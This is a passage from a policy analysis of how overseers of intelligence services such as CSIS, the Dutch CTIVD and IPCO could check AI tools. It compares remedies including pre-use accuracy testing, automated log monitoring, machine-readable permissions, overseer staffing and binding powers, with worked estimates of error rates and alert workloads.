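Neutral rules also depend on the service noticing that a tool has changed the nature of its work. In its review of a secret collection technology, NSIRA found that CSIS had wrongly described a new capability as an extension of existing know-how. As a result, CSIS did not consult the public safety department in time, according to Global News' *CSIS may have broken rules with new secret surveillance tech*. A service could easily make the same mistake with AI, because an agent that searches a database may look like a faster version of the old search tool. The first question in the British aid is whether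 a model is a new capability, a step change in scale or only a minor improvement. Someone outside the team that wants the tool should answer that question.

How much overseers can learn from access to systems also depends on the records in them, as the CTIVD found with the Dutch analysis tools in 2019. Horsley found that guidance on AI tools was spread across the New Zealand agencies' document systems, and wanted each tool to have a single source of information that was current and easy to find.

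Existing law seems broad enough to cover most uses of AI, and a separate AI statute would add little coverage. It does much less to ensure that a model works and that people can still control the scale of its use. Specific duties to test, record and report could fill much of this gap, and they would not require a definition of AI if they applied to any software that selects people for attention or runs searches on its own.

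### What the remedies would catch and cost

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Inaccurate models, including those that work badly for particular groups | Misuse, and faults that a later update introduces | Test data and delay |
| Automated monitoring of logs | Missing permissions and unusual searches | Improper searches with a plausible reason | Following up false alarms |
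| Machine-readable permissions | Forbidden searches, before they run | False reasons for a search | Adapting old systems |
| More technical staff at the overseer | Faults that require judgement to recognise | Whatever they have no time to examine | Salaries and suitable offices |
| Binding powers over methods | Nothing by themselves, but they can stop faults that other checks find | Faults nobody has found | Delay, including in urgent cases |

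The first check on any model that picks out people should be an accuracy test before use, because later checks of permissions and logs can't reveal that the model is inaccurate. But the success rate is hard to measure precisely when the threat is rare. If a service has only 20 known cases and the model recognises 18, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because harmless records are plentiful. An overseer should ask for both rates and the number of cases behind each. In an emergency, it may be reasonable to accept a less thorough test for a limited time.

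Once agents run large numbers of searches, automated monitoring is the only realistic way to check every one. The staff time it requires depends mainly on the number of false alarms. Suppose a team's agents run 100,000 queries a day, of which 100 are improper. A monitoring program that catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the proper queries would produce about 1,080 alerts a day. If each alert took five minutes to follow up, the work would occupy 11 people full-time. If the program wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the proper queries, two people could do it.

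Overseers may need AI for some of this work. Australia's IGIS (2026) does not yet use AI in oversight, but began exploring possible uses for its office this year. An overseer should be careful about buying the same model the service uses, because both could then miss the same mistakes.

Machine-readable permissions would prevent some breaches that monitoring could only detect afterwards. A permission might allow one team to look up people connected with a particular case until 30 June, with at most 200 searches a day and no matching with location data. The system would check these conditions before each search, however fast an agent worked, although a dishonest analyst could still name the wrong case. The Dutch ministers already plan to link access to the duration of a permission. Limits on volume and on combining datasets would be a natural next step, though fitting them to older systems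 could be difficult.

These checks require people who understand the systems. In 2022 the Dutch government promised the CTIVD ten extra posts to supervise the Temporary Act, but the committee did not have office space for the new staff. When the act took effect in July 2024 and gave the CTIVD new powers, the committee could carry out only part of its new work. It moved into a second office in March 2025 and expected to be supervising fully later that year.

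An outside panel can provide rare expertise more cheaply. Computer Weekly describes the British panel as six experts who advise IPCO. Such a group can write good questions and help with difficult cases, but it is too small to inspect many systems regularly.

Short technical inspections might also save the services some work, because direct access to a model and its logs could replace some written questions. CSIS counted 30 reviews involving it in 2025, along with 71 requests for information and briefings from its reviewers. It wants to find out whether oversight can be streamlined.

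Binding powers would matter most when a service and its overseer disagree. In December 2023, the CTIVD told the heads of the Dutch services that their cooperation with private parties was unlawful because it lacked an adequate legal basis. The heads rejected this conclusion in April 2024, as did the ministers in August. The CTIVD took the dispute to parliament in February 2025 because it believed the unlawful situation was continuing and posed considerable risks to people's rights. The services and ministers could also reject an objection to a model, because the CTIVD's binding power does not cover methods of analysis.

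Requiring advance approval of every method would be too slow, because services may change their software every week. It would also make the overseer partly responsible for designs it later has to review. It would be better to let the overseer suspend a method when a service has skipped a required test or cannot account for its searches. The service could appeal to a court. If lives were at risk, a minister could let the service keep using the method for a few days, provided that a person checked every result before anyone acted on it.
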